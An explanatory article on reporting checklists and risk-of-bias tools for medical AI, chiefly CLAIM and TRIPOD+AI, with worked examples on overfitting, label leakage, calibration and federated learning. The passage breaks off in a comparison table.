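# CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST: Reporting Checklists and Risk-of-Bias Tools for Medical AI, and Their Use on Federated Learning Studies

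## Prediction models, checklists, bias tools and federated learning

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that estimates the probability that a person has, or will have, a given health outcome. Doctors use these models to help decide whom to test, treat, refer or monitor more closely. The models range from short regression equations to large neural networks. Researchers publish thousands of them a year, but very few enter routine care. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone, and attribute the low uptake partly to weak study design and incomplete reporting (*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, 2024).

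A reporting checklist lists the items that a paper must disclose. CLAIM does this for AI studies of medical images, and TRIPOD+AI does it for clinical prediction models generally. A risk-of-bias tool, such as PROBAST (2019) or its successor PROBAST+AI (2025) for prediction models, is a structured set of questions for judging whether a model's reported performance is believable. Federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together without pooling their patient records, makes both checklists and risk-of-bias tools harder to apply because no single analyst can look at all the data.

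### From patient records to a published AUC

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, 24 hours after an adult is admitted, the probability that the patient will die before discharge. An analyst pulls the records of 10,000 past admissions, 300 of which ended in death. The outcome is death in hospital. The predictors are the characteristics used to make the estimate: age, blood pressure, blood results, diagnosis codes and about thirty others. Machine learning papers usually call predictors "features" and the outcome the "label" or "target".

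The analyst fits a model and calculates its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the C statistic for a yes-or-no outcome. The AUC measures discrimination as the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fictional model has an AUC of 0.97.

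That is suspiciously good, possibly because of overfitting. A model with many predictors, built on records with few deaths, will fit the quirks of those records as well as the patterns that will recur next year. Collins and colleagues measured this effect using data on 20,207 trauma patients. They built models of death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten noise variables, using samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. A model built on all the data had a C statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent C statistic, which is computed on the same records used to build the model, ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high. In very large samples the excess almost disappeared.

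Internal validation corrects for this by splitting or resampling the development data. Analysts often set aside a random 30% of patients for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against this in most cases because it leaves too few patients for both development and testing, and because an analyst who dislikes the result can split the data again. They prefer bootstrapping. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original records, with replacement, repeats every modelling step on it, and measures how much better the resulting model performs on that sample than on the original data. The average gap over about 500 repetitions is the optimism, which the analyst subtracts from the apparent figure. In the fictional hospital, the optimism is 0.02, which lowers the AUC to 0.95.

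Diagnosis codes can leak the outcome into a model's predictors because hospital coders finalise them after discharge. A code for brain death can therefore appear in the record of a patient whose risk the model is supposed to estimate on day one. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models on only the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and got AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976 for death in hospital. No patient was in both the training and test data, but separating patients doesn't prevent this leakage because the codes themselves contain information recorded after the prediction is supposed to be made. Of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within the same admission, 37 had used these codes, although the database's documentation warns against it.

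Ramadan and colleagues call this temporal label leakage. Data leakage in the stricter sense happens when information from the test data reaches model development, for instance when a patient with two admissions appears in both the training and test data, or when the analyst fills in missing values with averages computed from all the records. Either way, the measured performance usually rises although the model is no better.

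Without the codes, the fictional model's AUC is 0.81. The timing of a prediction also affects the AUC, even when every predictor is legitimate, because death is easier to predict a day ahead than a week ahead. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, an intensive care study, reports high AUCs for the last 48 hours of a stay and substantially lower ones over the whole stay.

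An AUC also leaves out calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 die. Halve every prediction and the ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUC does not move, yet every stated risk is now half what it was. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give a real case. They took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients, and applied it to 38,642 others from the same trial. The C statistic was a respectable 0.81 and the total number of deaths almost exactly as predicted. But the calibration slope was 0.72, where 1 is ideal and anything lower means that the predictions are too extreme. Above a predicted risk of about 20% the model overstated the danger. (It was accurate between 5% and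 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to turn on the number, so it might still be useful.)

The last step is external validation, which tests the finished model, unchanged, on participants whose data were not used to develop it. In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) write that internal validation addresses reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation addresses whether the model works in other settings. The fictional model's AUC drops to 0.76 at a second hospital. When several hospitals contribute data, researchers can instead leave one out of training and test the model there, which is called held-out-site validation, and can repeat this for each hospital. A British team did this by region for a model of deterioration in covid-19, with 74,944 patients in nine regions, and found C statistics between 0.75 and 0.77.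 Collins and colleagues argue that even such consistent results do not make a model permanently "validated", because patients and care differ between places and change over time.

### Reporting, bias and applicability

A reader of the fictional hospital's paper needs to check three separate things: whether it reports everything the team did, whether its AUC is systematically wrong, and whether its patients resemble the reader's own. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance in its target population. This error can overstate or understate performance. It differs from imprecision, which appears as a wide confidence interval when the test sample is small. Applicability is how well the participants, predictors and outcome match the question or use the assessor has in mind.

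Reporting quality, risk of bias and applicability can differ within the same study. If the hospital had published its first version, the paper could list all the predictors, state that coders finalised the diagnosis codes after discharge, give the number of deaths, share the analysis code and satisfy every item on a reporting checklist. Its AUC of 0.95 would still be useless as a guide to how the model will perform on day one of an admission, when those codes are not yet final. A second team might do everything properly, fixing the predictors at 24 hours, handling missing values sensibly and using bootstrapping throughout, but because of a word limit leave out when they measured the predictors and what they did about missing values. An assessor would have to answer "no information" to the questions on those points and may well rate the study "unclear", even though it is sound. A children's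 hospital would have little use for either model, since both concern adults.

Readers need complete reporting to judge a study's risk of bias, but complete reporting is not evidence that the risk is low. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, write that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool", and warn that poor reporting can mask flaws in a study's design or conduct. Researchers still use checklists to score papers. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object that these scores are not comparable, because the threshold for a well-reported paper is 70% of items in one study and 80% in another, and two papers with the same percentage may have omitted entirely different items.

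### Who uses the tools, and who writes them

Authors are the first users, and the TRIPOD+AI developers recommend opening the checklist early in the writing. Several journals require a completed copy showing where each item appears in the manuscript. Peer reviewers come next, at the only stage when an outsider can still get a missing detail added or an analysis redone before publication. Systematic reviewers, who collect and appraise all the published studies on a question, apply PROBAST after publication, when omissions are usually not corrected. Other intended users, according to Moons and colleagues, are regulators, guideline panels and hospital staff deciding whether to adopt a model.

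Experts agree on the items through an organised process, usually a Delphi survey. In *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) give the survey's defining features as anonymous voting, repeated rounds and controlled feedback, meaning that panellists see how the group voted before they vote again. In the traditional form, the panel proposes the items, but a common modification starts from a list the organisers have drawn from the literature.

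TRIPOD+AI used a Delphi survey to choose its items. Its steering group assembled 65 candidate items from earlier checklists and reviews, and 170 people rated them. The group kept items that at least 70% of raters considered desirable or essential, and dropped, merged or reworded the rest. In a second round, 200 people rated 59 items. Participants in an online meeting then discussed and voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still short of agreement. The final checklist has 27 main items. The organisers of PROBAST+AI ran three rounds with a threshold of 80%. These thresholds are conventions, and organisers do not apply them rigidly. The TRIPOD+AI item on patient and public involvement got 69%, but it still went to the meeting and is in the final checklist. A Delphi survey records what informed people think a paper must contain, but does not test whether papers that comply describe better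 models.

### How federated learning works

The fictional hospital had only 300 deaths in its data. Records from more hospitals would include more deaths and more varied patients, but privacy law and local rules often prevent hospitals from pooling them. Federated learning sends the model to the data instead. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google devised the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In medicine the participants are usually hospitals, and papers call them sites, nodes or clients.

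Training runs in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model, which is a list of numbers (its parameters), to every participating site.
2. Each site trains the model further on its own records.
3. Each site returns its updated parameters to the server. The patient records stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates into one new model and sends that out again.

The rounds continue until the model stops improving or meets another preset criterion. Some federations have no server, and their sites pass the model along in a fixed order.

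The usual rule for combining the updates is federated averaging:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the parameter list from site k, n_k is the number of records at that site, and n is the total across all sites. For example, hospital A has 8,000 admissions, hospital B has 2,000, and one of the model's parameters is the weight it gives to each decade of age. Both hospitals start the round with this weight at 0.40. Local training moves it to 0.50 at A and to 0.30 at B. The server computes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46, and both hospitals start the next round from that value.

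If each site took only one training step per round, using all its records, averaging the results would give exactly the same step as training on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues let each site take many steps before averaging, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments, but the result is no longer equivalent to pooled training. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was much worse than either network, whereas the average of two that had started from the same parameters was better than both. Every round therefore begins with all sites using the same model.

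Weighting by size also lets the large hospital dominate. B's own records gave 0.30, but it received 0.46. If B's patients are different, the shared model may suit them poorly, and an AUC computed over all patients will barely show this. Equal weights are an alternative. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies, including one on diagnosing a heart muscle disease from scans in which equal weights raised the overall AUC from 0.731 to 0.768. Keeping records at each hospital also doesn't guarantee privacy, because updates can sometimes reveal part of the data behind them.

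Everything so far describes horizontal federation, where the sites hold the same variables on different patients. In vertical federation, the sites hold different variables on the same patients, as when one institution has the scans and another has the genetic data. They must first match their patient records without revealing the patients' identities. Horizontal designs are far more common. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers, and 80 of them considered only horizontal designs.

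A federation can also be real or simulated. In a real one, separate hospitals keep their own records throughout, and the team has to cope with local coding habits, missing variables and limited computing power. In a simulated one, researchers divide a single dataset among artificial sites. This is an easy and reasonable way to test a new averaging rule, but a random division gives every site a similar mix of records, which removes the differences found between real hospitals. Researchers can also clean all the data centrally before dividing it, as Zhang and colleagues found in some papers. Hospitals that cannot pool their records cannot do this, and cleaning that uses averages over every record can leak test data into training.

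Some studies fall in between, such as one in Li and colleagues' review that treated 16 regions of the GUSTO-I heart attack trial as its sites. The regions really do differ, but anyone can download the whole trial as a single dataset (Riley and colleagues took their heart attack example from it), so the experiment tests the averaging but not the practical obstacles of federated learning.

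## CLAIM: the checklist for AI in medical imaging

Three journal editors, John Mongan, Linda Moy and Charles Kahn, published the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) in March 2020. They modelled it on STARD, the reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare a test's results with the best available evidence of who has the disease. CLAIM had 42 items, compared with STARD's 30, and several covered steps needed only when training a model, such as dividing the images between training and testing.

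In *Staking our CLAIM*, Kahn wrote that the checklist covers AI that diagnoses disease, sorts scans by urgency, generates or reconstructs images, or processes the text of imaging reports. It is meant for any specialty that uses images, including pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. Kahn edited the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, whose editorial board adopted CLAIM for submitted manuscripts. By February 2024, Google Scholar listed 608 citations of the checklist.

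### The 2024 update

A small group wrote the first version of CLAIM. For the second, a steering committee ran a formal Delphi survey. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) describes the survey and presents the new list. The committee recruited 73 volunteers, including physicians from several imaging specialties, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians, and 72 completed both rounds. They judged whether each existing item was appropriate and important, and proposed new ones. The article does not give the level of agreement an item needed to stay on the list.

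The new version has 44 items. The panel dropped the old item 11, which required authors to define their data elements and link them to a standard dictionary, and added an item on how the images were acquired. A comparison of the two lists shows two more new items, one on evaluation with internal data and one on the availability of software, model and data. Other items moved, so the numbers no longer match. Missing data was item 13 in 2020 and is now item 12, and trial registration went from the end of the list to the methods. Anyone reading a table of CLAIM results therefore has to check which version it follows.

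The answer options also changed, and authors now mark each item Yes, No or Not Applicable. Several panel members had asked for Not Applicable because some items do not fit every study. The developers encourage authors to give the page and line number for a Yes, and an explanation for a No or Not Applicable.

The panel also replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard", the benchmark against which a study measures the model, usually labels from radiologists or a laboratory result. "Ground truth" implies that the truth is known, but a radiologist's label may be wrong. The panel discourages the word "validation" as well. In machine learning, a "validation set" is the data used to choose a model's settings, but a doctor may take "validated" to mean that somebody has checked the model against the truth. CLAIM instead uses "tuning" for choosing the settings, "internal testing" for a test on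 held-out data from the same source, and "external testing" for what most of the literature on prediction models calls external validation.

The panel decided not to extend CLAIM to imaging biomarkers, such as those of radiomics, but reviewers of radiomics studies use the checklist anyway. Radiomics computes numerical features, such as texture, from images and looks for links between those features and disease.

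### What the 44 items cover

In the title and abstract (items 1 and 2), authors name the AI technique and summarise the design, number of patients, data sources, data split and main results. In the introduction (items 3 and 4), they describe current practice, the model's intended use and the study's hypothesis, which they should have fixed in advance. Under study design (items 5 and 6), they state whether the study is prospective or retrospective and what its purpose is, because a feasibility study needs different evidence from a trial meant to show that a model is no worse than a radiologist.

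Items 7 to 13 cover the data. For inclusion and exclusion criteria (item 8), authors should report the places, dates and care setting, and whether they took consecutive patients, a random sample or whichever patients were convenient. A convenience sample may contain mostly clear-cut cases, which are easier to classify. Item 9 covers preprocessing, such as resizing, which authors should describe in enough detail for others to repeat. Item 10 covers any selection of particular images or parts of images. If people made that selection by hand, authors should explain how it would work in practice. The remaining data items cover de-identification, missing data and the acquisition protocol, including the scanner's manufacturer and settings.

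Items 14 to 18 cover the reference standard. Vague reporting here can make all the results uninterpretable, so the definition has to be precise enough to replicate. Tejani and colleagues give "white matter lesion burden" as an example of a definition that is too vague, and would replace it with the lesions' location, three-dimensional size and number on named types of MRI image. Authors should also justify their choice of standard, give the number and qualifications of the annotators, describe the annotators' instructions and software, and explain how disagreements were measured and resolved.

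*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to turn free-text radiology reports into structured ones, and followed CLAIM 2024. Five radiology residents with two to three years' experience created the reference standard by correcting the model's output field by field against the original reports. They left 88.7% of 24,638 fields unchanged. Because the paper describes this procedure, a reader can see that the residents started from the model's answers instead of writing their own, which may have made them more likely to leave a doubtful field unchanged.

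Items 19 and 20 cover data partitions, and item 21 covers the size of the test set. Authors report the proportion of data in each partition, any systematic differences between partitions, and the level at which the partitions are separate. Tejani and colleagues write that this level should generally be the patient or higher, which guards against data leakage. "Higher" could mean the hospital, but no item mentions federated learning, so researchers reporting a federated imaging study have to decide for themselves how to describe their sites.

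The model items (22 to 24) should let another investigator rebuild the network. For a published design, a citation and a full account of every modification are enough. Authors also name their software versions and the source of the starting weights. For training (items 25 to 27), they report how they altered images to create extra training examples, when they stopped training, and the value of every hyperparameter, meaning a setting the team chooses rather than one the model learns, such as the size of each training step. Item 26 covers how the team chose its final model. This matters because a team that trained 50 models and picked the one with the best test result can no longer use that test set as an independent check of the model's performance.

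The evaluation group (items 28 to 34) includes performance metrics, confidence intervals, robustness analysis, explainability methods, internal and external testing, and trial registration. A team that did no external testing can still satisfy item 33 by noting and justifying the limitation.

In the results (items 35 to 39), authors give the numbers of patients included and excluded, preferably in a flowchart, and the demographic and clinical characteristics of each partition. They also report performance on every partition with its uncertainty, and analyse the cases that the model got wrong. Calibration has no item of its own. According to the explanation of item 38, authors may report it with or instead of a receiver operating characteristic curve analysis, so they can answer Yes to that item without showing whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

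The discussion items (40 and 41) cover limitations and implications for practice. The last three items, headed "other information", cover access to the full protocol, the availability of software, model and data, and the role of funders.

### A methods paragraph before and after

Here is a methods paragraph from an invented chest X-ray study. ResNet-50 is a widely used image-recognition network.

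> We collected chest X-rays from our hospital and removed poor-quality images. We resized and normalised the rest. Expert radiologists established the ground truth. We split the data randomly into training, validation and test sets (80/10/10), fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and validated the best model on the test set.

It reads like many published methods sections, and it fails most of the items it touches:

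| Phrase in the draft | Items | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "chest X-rays from our hospital" | 5, 6, 8, 13 | Design, purpose, dates, type of patient, how the team selected them, machines |
| "removed poor-quality images" | 8, 35 | What counted as poor, and how many images the team removed |
| "resized and normalised" | 9 | Image size, and which images supplied the averages |
| "Expert radiologists established the ground truth" | 14–18 | The finding they looked for, their number and experience, what they saw, how they settled disagreements |
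| "split the data randomly" | 20, 21 | Whether the team split by patient or by image, and why the test set has the size it has |
| "fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50" | 22–25 | Changes to the network, software, source of the weights, settings |
| "validated the best model" | 26, 28, 29, 33 | Best by what measure and on which data, the test metric and its uncertainty, any external testing |

The draft also leaves out de-identification and missing data (items 11 and 12). Two of the gaps could hide an inflated AUC. If the team split the data by image, X-rays of the same patient may be in both the training and test sets. If "best" means best on the test set, the reported AUC is the highest of several and may be high partly by chance. A rewritten version could read as follows.

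> This retrospective study developed a model to flag pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) so that radiologists can read those X-rays first. We included consecutive adults who had a frontal chest X-ray in the emergency department of Hospital A between January 2019 and December 2022. We excluded 310 X-rays that cut off part of a lung, which left 12,400 from 9,300 patients. Two fixed machines and one portable machine took the images (models and settings in Supplement 1). We deleted names, dates and hospital numbers from the files and masked any text in the images. Every X-ray had a label, and the model used no other patient data. Two radiologists with 8 and 12 years' experience labelled each X-ray independently, without seeing the original report (instructions and software in Supplement 2). They recorded a pneumothorax if they saw the edge of the lung with no lung markings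 beyond it. A third radiologist settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81. CT would have been a better reference standard, but few patients had a scan. We randomly assigned patients, not images, to training (7,440), tuning (930) and testing (930), and kept only the first X-ray of each test patient. The test set included 93 patients with a pneumothorax, enough for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.09 around an expected AUC of 0.90. We resized images to 512 × 512 pixels and standardised their brightness with the mean and standard deviation of the training images. We started from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and replaced its last layer with a single output. Supplement 3 contains the training script, with software versions and all settings. We trained 12 versions, chose the one with the highest AUC on the tuning set, and ran it once on the test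 set. We used 2,000 bootstrap samples to calculate a confidence interval for the test AUC. We had no images from a second hospital, so we do not know how the model performs elsewhere.

The new version is several times as long, but Tejani and colleagues recommend moving detail into supplements when a journal's word limit is tight. The new version meets the items in the table and the two that the draft left out. The team did no robustness analysis, so they would answer No to item 30, with an explanation.

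The study's weaknesses are now easy to see. All the patients came from one hospital, and the radiologists labelled the same X-rays that the model was given, so a pneumothorax too faint for them to notice counts as a healthy lung. If the team had split the data by image and said so, it could still have marked item 20 Yes, even if that split inflated the AUC.

### How authors fill in the form

Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli (2024), in *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging*, looked at how researchers use CLAIM in their own papers. They searched three databases in April 2023 and found 391 unique citations of the checklist, 118 of them from research papers that met their criteria. Two readers assessed each paper independently. Only 12 of the 118 papers (10%) supplied a completed checklist. Another 70 (59%) mentioned some form of adherence but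 did not supply a completed checklist, and the remaining 36 (31%) cited CLAIM for other reasons.

The readers then checked each item in the 12 completed checklists against the papers. On average, they could confirm 81% of the answers, with a range from 57% to 93%. On a 42-item form, that leaves about eight wrong or doubtful answers. Twelve forms are a small sample, but teams that attach one are probably more careful than average. *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* reports that only 7 of its 117 papers included a completed checklist or score (CLAIM, TRIPOD or a radiomics quality score), and the median rate of confirmed items was also 81%.

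Some completed *CLAIM* forms are hard to check. One on the website of the journal *Acta Orthopaedica* has an X against all 42 items and no page numbers. The 2024 instructions on page and line numbers address this problem if authors follow them, but they cannot prevent errors in the list of items itself. The supplement to *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) has a table of compliance with "CLAIM 2024" in which item 12 is the justification for the choice of imaging modality, whereas item 12 in the official list is the handling of missing data. A reviewer who trusted the numbering would take a Yes for item 12 to mean that the paper reports how missing data were handled.

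### What papers leave out

Koçak also led a much larger study that used reviewers' judgements rather than authors'. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) is an umbrella review (a review of reviews) covering 33 reviews that had applied the 2020 checklist to a total of 1,458 studies. Its item-level results come from 15 reviews that had published a full checklist for each paper, which together covered 421 unique studies.

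They measured adherence in two ways. The CLAIM score is the number of items reported, out of 42. CLAIM compliance is the percentage of applicable items reported. If a paper reports 26 items and 4 others do not apply to it, its score is 26 and its compliance is 26/38, or 68%. These are also the medians across the 421 studies. About one study in ten had a compliance below 50%. The reviews as a whole had similar results, with a weighted median score of 26 and a weighted median compliance of 66%.

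More than half of the 421 studies omitted each of the following, where it applied:

| Item | Number in 2020 | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification methods | 12 | 11 |
| Handling of missing data | 13 | 12 |
| Intended sample size | 19 | 21 |
| Statistical significance and uncertainty | 29 | 29 |
| Explainability methods and how the authors checked them | 31 | 31 |
| Flow of participants | 33 | 35 |
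| Demographic and clinical characteristics of each partition | 34 | 36 |
| Diagnostic accuracy and its precision | 36 | 38 |
| Analysis of misclassified cases | 37 | 39 |
| Registration | 40 | 34 |
| Access to the study protocol | 41 | 42 |

Some of these omissions are more serious than others. A commentary on the umbrella review, *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), singles out four areas: who was included and excluded, case characteristics, uncertainty in the results, and failure analysis. Without the first two, readers cannot tell whether the team picked easy cases or whether the patients resemble those at another hospital. A missing registration number matters less in a retrospective study of archived scans, for which registration is uncommon.

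It is unclear whether CLAIM has improved reporting. Compliance was higher in studies published after the checklist than in earlier ones, but the raw score was not significantly different, and neither measure has risen significantly since 2020. Zhong (2025), in *Reporting checklists*, attributes the improvement to authors' growing familiarity with standard practice, but adherence should then have kept rising after 2020 as more authors came across CLAIM. Studies in journals with a high impact factor did better, which could reflect stricter editors or better-resourced teams.

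The sample is also unbalanced, since one review of brain tumour studies supplied 222 of the 421 papers. The papers date back to 1997, and many were written before the checklist was published in 2020. The list of commonly missing items is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since several of the same gaps appear in reviews of other diseases. In *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer* (2024), for example, 9.5% of studies reported how they handled missing data and none described de-identification.

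### CLAIM as a score

Tejani and colleagues describe CLAIM as a guide to best practice and an educational tool for authors and reviewers. They write that it was "not designed as a scoring system", and note that some authors have used it as one. They give no pass mark or formula for a total score.

Many reviewers still add up the items. Alipour, Pooyan and colleagues (2023), in *Current Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence in MM Imaging*, had a single physician score each paper, with one point per item. Belue and Turkbey (2022), in *Tasks for artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, write that CLAIM can easily be converted to a percentage, and call the result "an objective assessment". Reviewers of covid-19 models used CLAIM to decide which papers to appraise further.

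A CLAIM total is a defensible but rough measure of how much a paper discloses, and it becomes misleading when reviewers treat it as a measure of how good the study is. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of AI for detecting inflammation around dental implants, presents CLAIM totals as an appraisal of "methodological quality". The highest-scoring study got 33 out of 40 (82.5%), but the total alone doesn't show that this study, like every other in the review, lacked external validation and did not report patient characteristics for each partition.

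*Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* disagrees with the developers and treats the lack of a scoring system as a defect, arguing that reviewers need numbers to assess risk of bias consistently. But adding points would not make CLAIM measure bias, because a study would still earn the point for a flaw it disclosed. The bladder cancer review shows a better way to assess bias consistently. It used CLAIM for reporting, a separate radiomics score for methods and PROBAST for risk of bias, and presented the three results side by side.

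Koçak, Köse and colleagues accept that CLAIM measures reporting, not methods, but they still want to quantify that reporting. They recommend using compliance, the percentage of applicable items that a paper reports, because the raw score penalises papers for items that do not apply to them. They also suggest that CLAIM's developers make compliance the standard measure. The commentary on their review agrees, and gives the example of a hospital testing a commercial product, which cannot be expected to report how the manufacturer initialised the model. The Not Applicable option allows compliance to be calculated properly, but the developers have not endorsed any such percentage.

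In either calculation every item counts the same, so naming the technique in the title counts as much as describing the reference standard. The umbrella review proposes that experts vote on weights for the items. The 2024 update contains no weights, and none are needed unless the items are added into a score. Reviewers who calculate a score sometimes change the weights unintentionally. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025), a review of 325 studies, split some items into subitems and scored each of them. The methods section, which has 28 items in the original list, then had a maximum of 38 points, while the title and abstract still had 2.

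Raters also have to decide how to score an item that a paper only partly reports. Item 25 covers image augmentation, stopping criteria and every hyperparameter, and many papers give the learning rate and little else. Koçak, Köse and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, and where a review had used subitems, they required at least half of the subitems to be reported. A stricter rule would have lowered their 68%. Of the 33 reviews they collected, 28 had more than one rater, but only 3 of those analysed how reliable the ratings were. Two of the three gave intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.815 and above 0.87. Those are high, but raters can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual items, and the review that reported 0.815 found that agreement varied from item to item.

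The developers have only partly addressed this. They split the old item on external data in two and explained in detail what each item should contain, but the form has no box for "partly", and they set no threshold for a Yes. Zhong thinks the subjectivity remains and that users need more worked examples. He also argues that the effort spent grading published papers would be better spent getting authors to use the checklist while they are designing the study.

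Some newer research fits CLAIM poorly. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input. Developers also train these models on public text, which may include the test cases. CLAIM has no item for either problem. The ultrasound team with the misnumbered table also filled in REFINE, a newer 44-item checklist for medical studies of language models and foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses).

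## TRIPOD+AI: the reporting guideline for clinical prediction models

CLAIM does not cover the many clinical prediction models that use no images. TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) has been the main reporting checklist for prediction models since 2015. The original version had 22 items, or 37 counting subitems, of which 25 applied to every study, six only to studies developing a model and six only to studies testing an existing one. Authors had to report where their data came from, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and predictors, how they handled missing values, and how well the model performed. They also had to report the full model, which for a regression means the intercept and all the coefficients.

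Anyone with those numbers can calculate a patient's risk. A random forest or a neural network has no such short equation, and readers sometimes cannot tell which predictors it uses. Collins and colleagues give this as one reason for replacing the checklist. They also cite new methods for calculating sample size, growing attention to fairness and open science, and many reviews that found key details missing from reports. Researchers published at least 731 covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic, so the number of incompletely reported models was growing.

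TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, is a single checklist for prediction models built with either statistical methods or machine learning. It replaces the 2015 version, which its developers told authors to stop using. It has 27 main items and 52 subitems. Each subitem is marked D (development), E (evaluation, the developers' word for validation) or both, and a study that both develops and evaluates a model has to address them all.

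### The items that matter most

Under item 5, the fictional hospital's analysts would give the source and dates of their records, explain why they used them, and say how well they represent the model's intended patients. Item 6 covers the setting, the number and location of centres, the eligibility criteria and any treatments. Treatment matters because it can change the outcome after the model has made its prediction. If doctors successfully treat most patients with a certain danger sign, a model built on those records may learn that the sign is harmless.

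Under item 8, authors define the outcome and report its time horizon and how and when it was assessed. A diagnosis that depends on someone's judgement needs more explanation than death does, including who made it and whether they had already seen the predictors, since an assessor who knows the blood results may let them influence the label. Item 9 covers the predictors, including when staff measured them. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), which adds guidance under each item, notes that this should be no later than the moment when the model is meant to be used. Reporting this timing accurately would reveal the leakage from the hospital's diagnosis codes.

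Item 10 requires authors to justify their sample size separately for development and evaluation. If they used all the available data, they must still argue that the data were enough. Item 11 covers missing data. Authors report how many values were missing for each predictor and how they handled them. If they filled in missing values with estimates, they should confirm that they did so separately for the training and test data.

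Item 13, on class imbalance, is new and easy to underrate. Authors who "balance" their data before training, as machine learning teams often do when an outcome is rare, must explain why and describe how they corrected the probabilities afterwards. For example, only 3% of the hospital's patients died. Suppose the analysts keep all 300 deaths and a random 300 of the 9,700 survivors. Deaths are now half of the training data, and the odds of death are 9,700/300, or about 32, times too high. A patient whose real risk is 3% gets a prediction of about 50%, though the AUC may hardly change.

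Item 22 replaces the old requirement to print the equation. Authors now provide the full model as a formula, code, a software object or an online interface, so that others can obtain predictions for new patients, and they state any restrictions on access. For clinical use, Item 27 covers what users should do when an input is missing or unreliable and how much expertise they need.

Discrimination and calibration, with calibration plots, are the minimum performance results under the expanded checklist (items 12e and 23a). Authors should report these results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. A paper on the heart attack model described earlier would not meet this standard if it reported only the C statistic.

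Twelve subitems address fairness. The developers call a model fair if it does not discriminate against groups of people or worsen existing health inequalities. Authors should describe known inequalities in the introduction, say whether they measured the outcome in the same way in every group, and address fairness again in the discussion. Item 14 covers "any approaches" they used to address fairness, so a team that used none has little to report under that item. Collins and colleagues caution that including enough patients from every group does not by itself make a model fair.

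The open science items (18a to 18f) cover funding, conflicts of interest, protocol, registration, data and code. Item 19 covers patient and public involvement. Authors can satisfy several of these items by stating that something was not done, such as "the study was not registered" or "no involvement", but most still skip them. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies on breast cancer pathology reports, found that eight did not mention patient involvement.

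### One mammogram model, two checklists

Both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI would apply to a study of a neural network that uses a woman's screening mammogram, age and family history to estimate her probability of developing breast cancer within five years. In this example, one hospital supplies the training data, another supplies the test data, and a cancer registry supplies the diagnoses.

| Topic | CLAIM 2024 | TRIPOD+AI |
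|---|---|---|
| Images | Scanner, settings, resizing, selection of images | General account of data preparation and quality checks |
| Age and family history | No item of their own | Definition, and how and when staff recorded them |
| Outcome | Reference standard, and the people who labelled the images | Definition, five-year horizon, blinding, end of follow-up |
| Sample size | Test set only | Development and evaluation |
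| Training | Augmentation, starting weights, every hyperparameter | Type of model and why, all building steps, tuning |
| Performance | Metrics with uncertainty, analysis of errors; calibration optional | Discrimination and calibration, overall and in key subgroups |
| Use in practice | Intended use and implications | The same, plus faulty inputs and users' expertise |

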